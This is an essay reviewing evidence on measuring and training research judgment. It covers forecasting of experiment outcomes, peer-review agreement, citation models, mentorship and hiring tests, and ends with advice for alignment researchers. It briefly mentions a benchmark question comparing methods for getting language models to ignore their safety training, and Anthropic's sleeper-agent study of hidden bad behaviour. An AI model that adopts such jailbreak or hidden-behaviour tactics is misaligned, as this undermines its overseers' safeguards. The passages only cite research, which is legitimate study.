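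Researchers forecasting a new experiment have no earlier p-value to use. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers forecast 22 results of new tests of established theories, from a social science programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. There was little evidence that they could predict the results. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that both the markets and the surveys in that project were right half the time. The sample was small. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study did predict new results well as a group, but they had first seen three results from the same experiment, which showed them how strongly workers responded to pay.

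BrainBench, a neuroscience test by Luo and colleagues, also uses results that are new to the person taking it. Each question shows the original abstract of a recent paper and a version in which the test's creators changed the results but kept the background and methods. Human experts picked the real version about 63% of the time, and language models averaged about 81%. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider this task easy because even a small language model can score over 80% after further training. A test-taker can also look for wording that doesn't fit the rest of the abstract, which isn't possible when predicting the result of an experiment that hasn't been run.

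### Whether seniority and specialist knowledge help

In DellaVigna and Pope's study, full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors at predicting results, and the least-cited third of the academics made the best forecasts. The academics had expected famous professors to predict better than new ones. The senior academics spent about as long on the survey as the others, so they hadn't rushed.

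Specialist knowledge made no clear difference either. Behavioural economists did no better than other economists or psychologists, and academics who had run studies with the same kind of online workers did no better than those who hadn't. DellaVigna and Pope also found that people were no more accurate about incentives on which they had published a paper, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5%.

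The results for replications are similar. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to survey answers from people who rated themselves as more expert, the share of correct predictions fell from 58% to 50%. Marcoci and colleagues had groups of beginners and groups of more experienced people estimate whether claims about COVID-19 would replicate, discuss their reasons, and revise their estimates. The beginners classified 69% of 29 claims correctly and the experienced groups 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier study that they describe, members of the public and first-year psychology students correctly predicted the results of 59% of replications after reading a short description, and 67% if they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

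Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked cancer researchers to predict the results of the first six replications in a large project. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five with reported results did. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has, were more accurate, while those who knew more about the specific topic were less accurate. But since all five replications failed, the most pessimistic person got the best score. The prominent researchers may just have been generally more sceptical, and the specialists more hopeful about work like their own. A test needs both successes and failures to show whether people can tell them apart.

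Knowledge may still help people predict results. Nearly all the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study already knew a lot about incentives, so their ranks and citations may not have reflected much difference in relevant knowledge. Online workers, who knew less, had considerably larger errors, mostly because they expected scores that were too low across all the versions. But a researcher deciding which of several experiments to run often needs only to put them in the right order. When DellaVigna and Pope looked only at how well people ordered the 15 versions, online workers did as well as the academics, and PhD students did better than either.

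The key-pressing task was also artificial, and people spent only about 20 minutes on all 15 forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts might have more of an advantage when questions require detailed knowledge of institutions or markets, or when they have time to deliberate. Many questions in AI research require similarly detailed technical knowledge.

### Predicting which AI research idea will work

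Wen and colleagues tested how well researchers predict results in their own field. Each question describes two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asks which did better on a set of benchmarks. The answers come from published papers. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, who had written an average of 19 papers each. Five experts who knew the area judged each of the 45 pairs of methods, spending about nine minutes on each prediction.

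The majority vote of the five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also looked at the best-scoring expert in each of the five topics, and this group got 60%. That is no evidence of skill, because they chose these experts by their scores on the same questions. Each topic had about nine pairs, and the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get about 69% right on average.

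The experts' agreement was also weaker than it looks. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, but each person's own vote counted towards that majority, so even five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time. Averaging helped DellaVigna and Pope's academics because each forecast contained some information as well as noise. If the individual forecasts contain almost no information, as may have been the case here, taking a majority vote would add little.

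An AI system did better than the experts on their 45 pairs, getting 64.4% right. Wen and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs of ideas and had it read related papers before answering. It got only seven more pairs right than the experts' majority, and a gap of this size could be luck. Its score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts didn't attempt, is stronger evidence that it can predict results. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored at about chance. The system also got 21 of 33 unpublished ideas right, though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

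The system's 77% accuracy matters for human training too, because it means the descriptions of the ideas contained cues about which would win. In the lens model's terms, the environment was fairly predictable, so the experts' poor scores weren't simply due to bad luck. Wen and colleagues suggest that impressive mathematics often misleads people. But at nine minutes a pair, a person would need about 900 hours to go through as many examples as the system did, and it isn't known whether people could learn the same cues from fewer.

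More recent results are similar. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained this way can match or beat much larger ones at comparing ideas in language processing. The paper doesn't test whether using such a model helps researchers choose better projects.

### Predicting how a neural network will train

Published papers are an awkward source of test questions, because they rarely include failed ideas and test-takers may have heard of the successful ones. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by running new, small experiments. They made up simple datasets, such as points arranged in two spirals, and trained small neural networks on them using three different training recipes. The test-taker sees the data and the three recipes and predicts which gave the best result.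 To ensure a clear answer, they ran every recipe ten times and kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two.

Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 questions. They averaged 51%, where guessing would give 33%, and the best score was 66%. The best AI models scored about 76% on the full set of 500 questions, but the researchers' set had a larger share of questions about network architecture, on which the models score lower. Adjusting for this lowers the two best models' scores to about 74%, still well above the researchers' average. It is less clear that the models beat the best researcher, because a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

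The researchers showed no significant improvement as they went along, but this is weak evidence that practice doesn't help. Ren and colleagues don't say whether participants saw the correct answer after each question, and without those answers they had little to learn from. Even with them, the test could easily have missed some learning. Comparing the first 25 answers with the last 25 across ten people would reliably detect only an improvement of about 12 percentage points or more, which is a lot to expect from one short test.

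Another part of the study suggests a better way to teach. Ren and colleagues had an AI model answer new questions, write down the principles it was using, and track which ones led to correct answers. One principle was that when training is short, the recipe that moves the network furthest from its starting point without becoming unstable tends to give the best results. Giving a list of 20 such principles to GPT-4o, an older model, raised its score on 50 questions from 53% to 68%, but showing ten example questions to four newer models didn't reliably help them. This resembles the finding from lens model research that people learn more from being told how cues relate to outcomes than from outcomes alone. Ren and colleagues did not test the list on people, though that experiment would be easy to run.

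Good scores on this test are also possible without much understanding. Ren and colleagues made pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different data, chosen so that a different recipe won in each. The models they tested usually gave the same answer to both, so they got about half of these questions right. The models had learned which recipes tend to be good, but not when a usually good recipe would fail. A test for people could include similar pairs to distinguish those who rely on general rules of thumb from those who understand the problem in more detail.

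### Rating ideas before and after someone carries them out

Researchers more often rate how promising ideas seem than predict a specific number. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such ratings held up after the ideas were carried out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human experts and others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Expert reviewers had rated them in an earlier study. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, within a topic the researcher had chosen. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI system.

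The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the main idea. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, then rated the papers on similar scales from 1 to 10.

| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
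| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards the human ideas had higher average scores, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Individual reviewers' quirks can't easily explain this, because they would mostly cancel out in the averages. The reviewers seem to have shared a mistaken impression of how good the AI ideas were.

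The ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas were best within each group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For overall ratings, it was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With about 20 ideas in each group, these figures are imprecise, and most of them are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so disagreement between reviewers would lower the correlations even if each reviewer had some foresight. The later ratings were also opinions, although those reviewers could see how well each method had worked.

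The reviewers' comments help explain what went wrong. Before the experiments, they often assumed that an idea would work and rated how exciting it would be if it did. One AI idea impressed them partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the study with automatic scoring to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, but excluding them changed the results little. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, poorly chosen measures and high running costs. Some of these problems were visible in the proposals, so reviewers might do better if the review form had a separate question about each.

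### How many predictions it takes to score one person

An employer using a prediction test would need to know that people who score well today would also score well next month. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether accuracy on one forecast predicted accuracy on the others. They chose a forecast for a pay rate between two that people had already seen, so it mainly required a sensible calculation. Online workers who were 100 points closer on this forecast were about 31 points closer on average on the rest. The figure was 24 points for students but only about 10 for the academics.

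They then used this forecast, together with measures such as confidence and time spent, to pick out the people likely to be most accurate. The top fifth of students chosen this way were about 15% more accurate than the average academic, but the same method didn't find a better-than-average group among the academics. Identifying careless or confused people is easier than ranking people who are all fairly competent, and most applicants for research jobs are fairly competent.

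The ArchitectureIQ results are a hint that experts really do differ in skill. Two of the ten researchers tied for the best score, 66%. If all ten were equally skilled, two or more would score that high only about 2% of the time. But this doesn't make any one researcher's score reliable.

Suppose that researchers' true success rates on such a test have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 50 questions, luck adds a standard deviation of about 7 points, so skill would account for only about a third of the variation in scores. Raising that share to 80% would take about 400 questions, or about 100 if the true standard deviation were 10 points. At the nine minutes per question that Wen and colleagues' experts took, 400 questions would take about 60 hours and 100 would take about 15.

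Asking for probabilities instead of a single choice should reduce these numbers somewhat, because a confident correct answer then counts for more than a hesitant one. Researchers could also spread the questions over a year of ordinary work, much as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters did. As with project choices, groups are easier to measure than individuals. Ten trainees who each answer 50 questions provide 500 answers, enough to compare a training course with an alternative if the course has a fairly large effect.

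### What a prediction test for alignment researchers would measure

An alignment laboratory could build a test like this from its own unpublished experiments. It could ask, for example, which of two training methods reduced sycophancy more, or whether a probe that detects deception in one model also worked on another. Participants would give probabilities, and the laboratory would score them against the recorded results. It would have to include failed experiments and avoid questions whose answers participants might have heard from colleagues. It should also compare participants with a simple rule, such as always predicting that the established method will do better, because a single p-value threshold predicted as well as the replication markets did.

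A good score would be evidence of tactical judgment. It would show that someone has realistic expectations about methods and can tell likely successes from likely failures. That would help them avoid wasting weeks on an experiment that is unlikely to work, and notice when a result is surprising enough to check. Other tests, including TasteVal and rTaste, combine such predictions with tasks in which participants choose experiments.

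However, as with tournaments, a good forecaster may not choose good experiments, and in one respect the two skills pull in opposite directions. A forecaster gets the best scores on questions with obvious answers. An experimenter learns little from those, because the result will probably only confirm what they already thought. In information theory, a yes-or-no result with probability $p$ provides on average

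$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. If a researcher thinks an experiment has a 99% chance of success, its result is worth only 0.08 bits. At 90% it is worth 0.47 bits, and at 50% it is worth a full bit. A researcher with accurate probabilities can use them to find the experiments whose results are really in doubt. But someone who chose experiments in order to predict them correctly would choose badly.

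Uncertainty alone doesn't make an experiment worthwhile, since a coin toss also gives one bit of information. Like tournaments, these tests don't measure how valuable an answer is or how well the question was chosen. For example, a test could ask whether a model trained to write insecure code would also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, as Betley and colleagues found. Someone with good tactical judgment might give a sensible probability, but they wouldn't have had to think of checking unrelated questions, which was a large part of the discovery.

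## Records of careers, peer review and hiring

Universities, funders and conferences have been choosing people and projects for decades, and their records show the outcomes of many of those choices. Unlike prediction tests, these records cover whole careers, so they include the results of strategic choices. Their measures of success are cruder, usually citations, prizes or a supervisor's rating. The records also rarely show what the rejected people and projects would have achieved.

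### When scientists do their most-cited work

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. By that count, a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. They call this the random-impact rule, and they also found it in six other disciplines.

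Sinatra and colleagues found that physicists' later papers did no better than their earlier ones, after allowing for how many papers people wrote at each stage. If experience steadily improved physicists' choice of problems, the later papers should have done better. The result resembles the finding that therapists don't improve with practice, but it is weaker evidence about learning, because a young scientist's papers often benefit from a supervisor's judgment and an older scientist's may depend on the judgment of students.

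Luck alone could not explain the records, because some physicists' papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which a paper's citations $c$ are

$$c = Q\,p$$

Here $p$ is the potential of the project, which each scientist draws at random from the same distribution. $Q$ is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a career. Someone with a $Q$ of 4 would get twice as many citations from the same project as someone with a $Q$ of 2.

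The factor seems stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated $Q$ separately for the first and second halves of 823 long careers. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than they would if the papers had been published in random order. Ranking physicists by $Q$ also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

One paper reveals little about $Q$, however. On a logarithmic scale, the model's estimates give project potential a variance of 0.93 and $Q$ a variance of 0.21. If projects are independent, the share of the variation in people's average scores over $n$ papers that comes from $Q$ is

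$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.93/n}$$

This is 18% for one paper, 53% for five and 82% for twenty. A hiring committee impressed by an applicant's single famous paper is therefore mostly responding to luck. Twenty papers would be much better evidence, but few applicants for junior research jobs have written that many.

### Why Q is not a measure of judgment

In the model, the choice of project is luck, and $Q$ is what a scientist makes of it. The data contain only citations, which depend on both. A physicist who always found projects with twice the usual potential would get the same $Q$ as one who chose ordinary projects and carried them out, or publicised them, twice as well. Research judgment could therefore be a large part of $Q$ or hardly any of it. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where differences in $Q$ come from, and list education, institution, gender and the size of the research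 community as possible influences. Their main sample also leaves out everyone who quit research early.

Fame is another possible explanation. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, cites evidence that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, often with the same misprints. He simulated 1,000 scientists of equal talent with 25 papers each. The simulated scientists were more likely to copy a citation if its author was already well cited. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen about 0.2% of the time by chance alone.

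Simkin showed in a simulation that a few people can dominate citation counts without being more talented, but he didn't show that this happens in physics. His simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the simulation can't test whether $Q$ stays stable over a career. Real citations carry some information about quality. Simkin found 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a top award in mathematics, on a list of the most-cited scientists that included under 1% of mathematicians. But the other 16 were missing, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

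Later research has also found exceptions to the random-impact rule. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the $Q$ model explains differences between scientists but not changes within a career. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' three most-cited papers come closer together than they would by chance. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), the rule held in every sample except the one of academics who had received tenure.

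A cluster of successful papers might come from one good strategic choice that led to several successes, or from a generous grant, a strong team or a field that suddenly became popular. In each case the papers are not fully independent, so even twenty of them provide less evidence about a person than the calculation above implies. The exceptions also don't suggest that judgment grows with experience. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023), which measures innovation separately from citations, found that scientists' most innovative work tends to come earlier than chance would predict.

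### Whether good mentors pass on their judgment

Even if experience alone teaches little, young researchers might learn good judgment from someone who already has it. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for signs of this in the records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records up to that point, including citations, number of students and university rank. They counted only the prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize, so those students could not have chosen a mentor because of it.

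The table shows how many times as likely the future prizewinners' students were to succeed. The second column adjusts for differences such as how many students the mentor had and how often other scientists cited the student. A "superstar" is someone who won a prize, joined the US National Academy of Sciences and ranked in the top quarter of their field for citations.

| Student's later success | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
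|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Became a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem. Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few of their papers with them, which makes it less likely that their success came simply from inheriting a fashionable subject.

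Future prizewinners may instead have attracted better students. Ma and colleagues matched the mentors, not the students, and assumed that mentors with similar records would attract students of similar ability. The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference. For about ten years after graduating, the prizewinners' students were cited less than the others, at 28 citations a year against 37, but they later overtook them.

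These checks make a large difference in general ability unlikely, but they don't rule out a difference in judgment. A student with good taste might notice which of two equally cited professors has better ideas and choose that one. The student's later success would then partly reflect the judgment they arrived with. Prizes and academy elections also depend on nominations and votes, and a mentor who has since become famous may be able to help with both. The adjustment can't remove differences that nobody measured, and it may hide some of the benefit of good teaching, because a well-taught student should be cited more.

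Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analysed 18,856 researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more for success than graduate mentors. Selection could also explain this, because professors see more of a track record when they hire a postdoctoral researcher than when they admit a graduate student.

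Nazi Germany's expulsion of mathematics professors provides better evidence that teachers matter, because it changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to their students' talent. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a PhD student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. So good departments seem to cause some of their students' success. But they offer contacts, reputation and technical teaching as well as an example of good judgment, and the career records can't separate the effects of each.

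### How often reviewers agree

Peer reviewers use something close to research judgment when they decide which papers and proposals deserve support. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, as organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. They revisit this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference.

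| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 50% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

About half of the programme would have been different with other reviewers. The committees still did better than chance, since random decisions in 2021 would have reversed about 77% of acceptances. Agreement was worst on the best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A fellowship or fund that accepts only a few applicants may face the same difficulty.

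The people who knew the papers best also disagreed, so careless reviewing can't be the whole explanation. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about how to rank the papers they had written together. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. They don't think organisers should try to eliminate these differences of opinion, because reviewers who all made the same mistake might reject a certain kind of good paper every time.

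Agreement on grant proposals can be lower still. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't bring different panels closer together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, NIH (2017) reports agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. So when a research team agrees about a project after discussing it, another competent team might not reach the same view.

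The Incidental Economist's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas* points out that all the applications in this experiment had won funding, and reviewers may find it easier to tell good proposals from bad ones than to tell good ones apart. But agreement was also low when 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had not won funding. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of only about 0.2.

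The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much adding reviewers helps. If one reviewer's score has reliability $r_1$, the average of $k$ reviewers has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k r_1}{1+(k-1)r_1}$$

A reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers implies about 0.08 for one, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviews at some funders are more reliable. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures between 0.18 and 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, and between 0.38 and 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

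More knowledgeable reviewers don't necessarily agree more. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest, whatever the reviewers' expertise. Part of that gap arises because two people who reject most applications will often agree by chance. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They considered factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and found mostly small effects. They only observed existing practice, so an experiment that changed how reviewers work might still find a larger effect.

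### Whether review scores predict success

Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations that the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

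Part of this contrast comes from range restriction. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation weakens when the scores cover only a narrow range. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected three quarters would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted quarter. The observed correlation there was 0.05, but chance could explain the rest of the gap.

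Range restriction also matters in a dispute about NIH grants. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. After they accounted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, a grant with a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) led to about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. The reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' records.

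*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 NIH grants that had scored in the top 20 percentiles. Fang and colleagues argued that this range matters most because the NIH now seldom funds anything below it. Within it, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications, with the grants then awarded among them by lottery.

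The two sets of results are closer than they seem. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 15% is about 44 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Fang and colleagues' figure of 1% implies a correlation of about 0.09, which is nearly the same size. A funder that followed the scores would therefore gain a noticeable number of citations over thousands of grants, but the scores would hardly help it choose between two good proposals.

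Scientists who score just below a funding cutoff may do as well as those who score just above it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares scientists who narrowly lost and narrowly won NIH grants early in their careers. Over the next ten years, the narrow losers had a 16.4% chance of publishing hit papers, against 14.0% for the narrow winners. Losing may have made some of them work harder, or some of the weaker losers may have left research.

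### How well hiring tests predict performance

Employers face the same problem as funders, because they can measure the performance only of people they hired. Suppose that a test correlates 0.2 with performance among employees, but that applicants' scores were twice as spread out. If $r$ is the correlation among employees and $U$ is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees', the usual estimate for all applicants is

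$$r_c = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $U = 2$, this gives 0.38. The correction is reasonable if the employer selected people with the test and knows both spreads. If not, it can be badly wrong. For example, the grants that Fang and colleagues studied had scores with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentile points, compared with about 29 for all applications, so the formula would turn their correlation of 0.09 into about 0.4. It gives only about 0.2 for Li and Agha's wider set of grants. Both figures depend on guesses about unfunded proposals.

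Hiring researchers made a related mistake for decades, according to *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Earlier reviews applied large corrections for a narrow spread of scores, even to studies that needed little correction. In many of these studies, current employees took a new test that the employer hadn't used to hire them, so their scores were often nearly as spread out as applicants' scores. The table compares the new estimates with those in an influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Each figure is an estimated correlation with job performance.

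| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as debugging a program. Some personnel psychologists think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little, so the true figures may be higher.

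The change also affected which methods look best. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor, ahead of ability tests. Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* notes more broadly that methods designed for a specific job generally predict better. For a research job, this favours asking candidates to plan an experiment or interpret a confusing result over giving them a general reasoning test.

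But these averages come from many kinds of job, and performance is often measured by a supervisor's rating. A supervisor can see whether a new researcher's experiments are well designed, so a rating is a reasonable measure of tactical judgment. The supervisor usually doesn't know which research direction was right, however, so an interview could predict ratings of strategic judgment well just because the interviewer and the supervisor share opinions.

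### What an employer gains from a weak test

Even a weak test can be useful to an organisation with many applicants. If test scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, the people it selects will on average perform better than the applicant pool by

$$\text{gain} = r \times i$$

Here $r$ is the test's correlation with performance and $i$ is the average test score of the people selected. Test scores and performance are both measured in standard deviations from the applicant average. The top 5% of a bell curve average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting them with a test that has a correlation of 0.4 gives a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.2 gives about 0.4.

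| Share of applicants selected | Gain if the correlation is 0.2 | Gain if it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 1.07 |

Using a weak test to select one applicant in twenty raises the average quality of those selected more than using a test twice as good to select half of them. A short, cheap exercise may therefore be worthwhile for an alignment fellowship with hundreds of applicants, even if it measures research judgment badly. It would be of little use to a team choosing between two finalists.

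The gain of 0.41 is also larger than the average effect of critical-thinking teaching, which was 0.30, though the first figure is for job performance and the second for test scores. But selection doesn't make anyone more skilled. If the rejected applicants take similar jobs elsewhere in the field, losses at other organisations partly offset the gain, whereas good training would increase the field's total skill.

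The same test is a weak predictor of any one person's performance. With a correlation of 0.4 and a 5% acceptance rate, about 19% of the people selected would perform below the applicant average. Only about one in five would be among the 5% of applicants who would have performed best. Because that top group is the same size as the group accepted, the organisation would also turn away about four in five of the best applicants. With a correlation of 0.2, it would turn away about nine in ten.

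## What alignment training programmes and funders have tried

Alignment fellowships usually select and train researchers in the same programme. They choose a few applicants, give each a mentor and a project for a few months, and later report how many published papers or found jobs. Experienced researchers also publish advice on developing research judgment without a programme. Hardly anyone has tested this advice, and the programmes mostly report outcomes that depend on much more than judgment.

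### Exercises for getting more feedback

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network on too little data, and his exercises are ways to get more examples and learn more from each. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the learner predicts what the mentor will say and why. If the mentor disagrees, the learner works out what the mentor knew or noticed, then restates the mentor's argument in their own words and asks what is still missing. Doing this five times a week for twelve weeks gives the learner 60 answers in the time it might take to finish one project.

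Nanda suggests guessing a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading it. He warns beginners not to assume that every choice in a paper had a good reason. For their own projects, learners write down what they expect to happen and why the idea seems good. Afterwards they hold a post-mortem, which includes asking whether the result came from luck, execution or a mistake of judgment.

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading about scientists who pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. He suggests listing ways one's research community has been wrong in recent years. People who find it hard to leave a direction could, he suggests, take a week or two every year or two to list the best alternatives and ask which they would choose if starting from scratch.

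A list of ideas also records the ones a researcher didn't pursue. In *My research logfile*, Carlini published old notes on attacking machine-learning systems after waiting long enough to judge them with hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five of the ideas he thought were good enough to write down.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, prefers puzzles with answers that people can check immediately, an approach he set out in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023). In one exercise, people think about a physics puzzle until they are 95% sure of the answer, look it up, and then consider how they could have solved it faster. In another, they plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, then try it and study whatever surprises them. These exercises provide many scored judgments about hard problems, but physics puzzles and games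 differ greatly from alignment research. The transfer experiments suggest that any benefit would depend on whether people learned a specific habit and remembered to use it at work.

The evidence for all these exercises is personal testimony. Nanda says paraphrasing is one of his most effective ways to learn from people. Olah thinks his taste has improved and that exercises like his helped, but he advises readers to treat them with some skepticism. Both became successful researchers, but they might have done so with different habits.

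Some indirect evidence supports these exercises. Predicting a mentor's answers resembles ShadowBox training, which brought trainees' decisions closer to an expert panel's. It could therefore work quickly, but it might also pass on the mentor's mistakes. Writing predictions down makes errors harder to forget, but forecasters in the Good Judgment Project didn't reliably improve just by seeing their scores, so learners probably need to analyse their errors as well as record their predictions.

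### Choosing and ordering experiments

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gives advice that relies more on quick experiments. *How I select alignment research projects*, by Perez, Sleight and Balesni, describes two ways he finds a project. He sometimes starts with a problem and looks for a method, and sometimes starts with a promising result and works out later what it is useful for. For instance, he once wondered how models would answer a question about their own situation, and asked them before reading much about the subject. After about a day of experiments like this, he writes up the results and asks colleagues whether the direction seems worth pursuing.

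Perez thinks starting from results works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good general direction. It is also less useful when the uncertainty isn't empirical. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of misbehaving model would be worth creating before Anthropic's "sleeper agents" project, which found that safety training can fail to remove a model's hidden bad behaviour. An experiment could show whether a particular misbehaving model was possible, but not whether it was the right one to study.

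In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) lists what he looks for in collaborators, with rough weights. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70% and driving the project's direction for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day choices and high-level direction. He says the weights suit his own very experimental research, and that he puts even more weight on execution for junior collaborators because he usually sets the direction himself. He believes most people can become good or great by these criteria with 6 to 18 months of practice, but this estimate mostly concerns execution.

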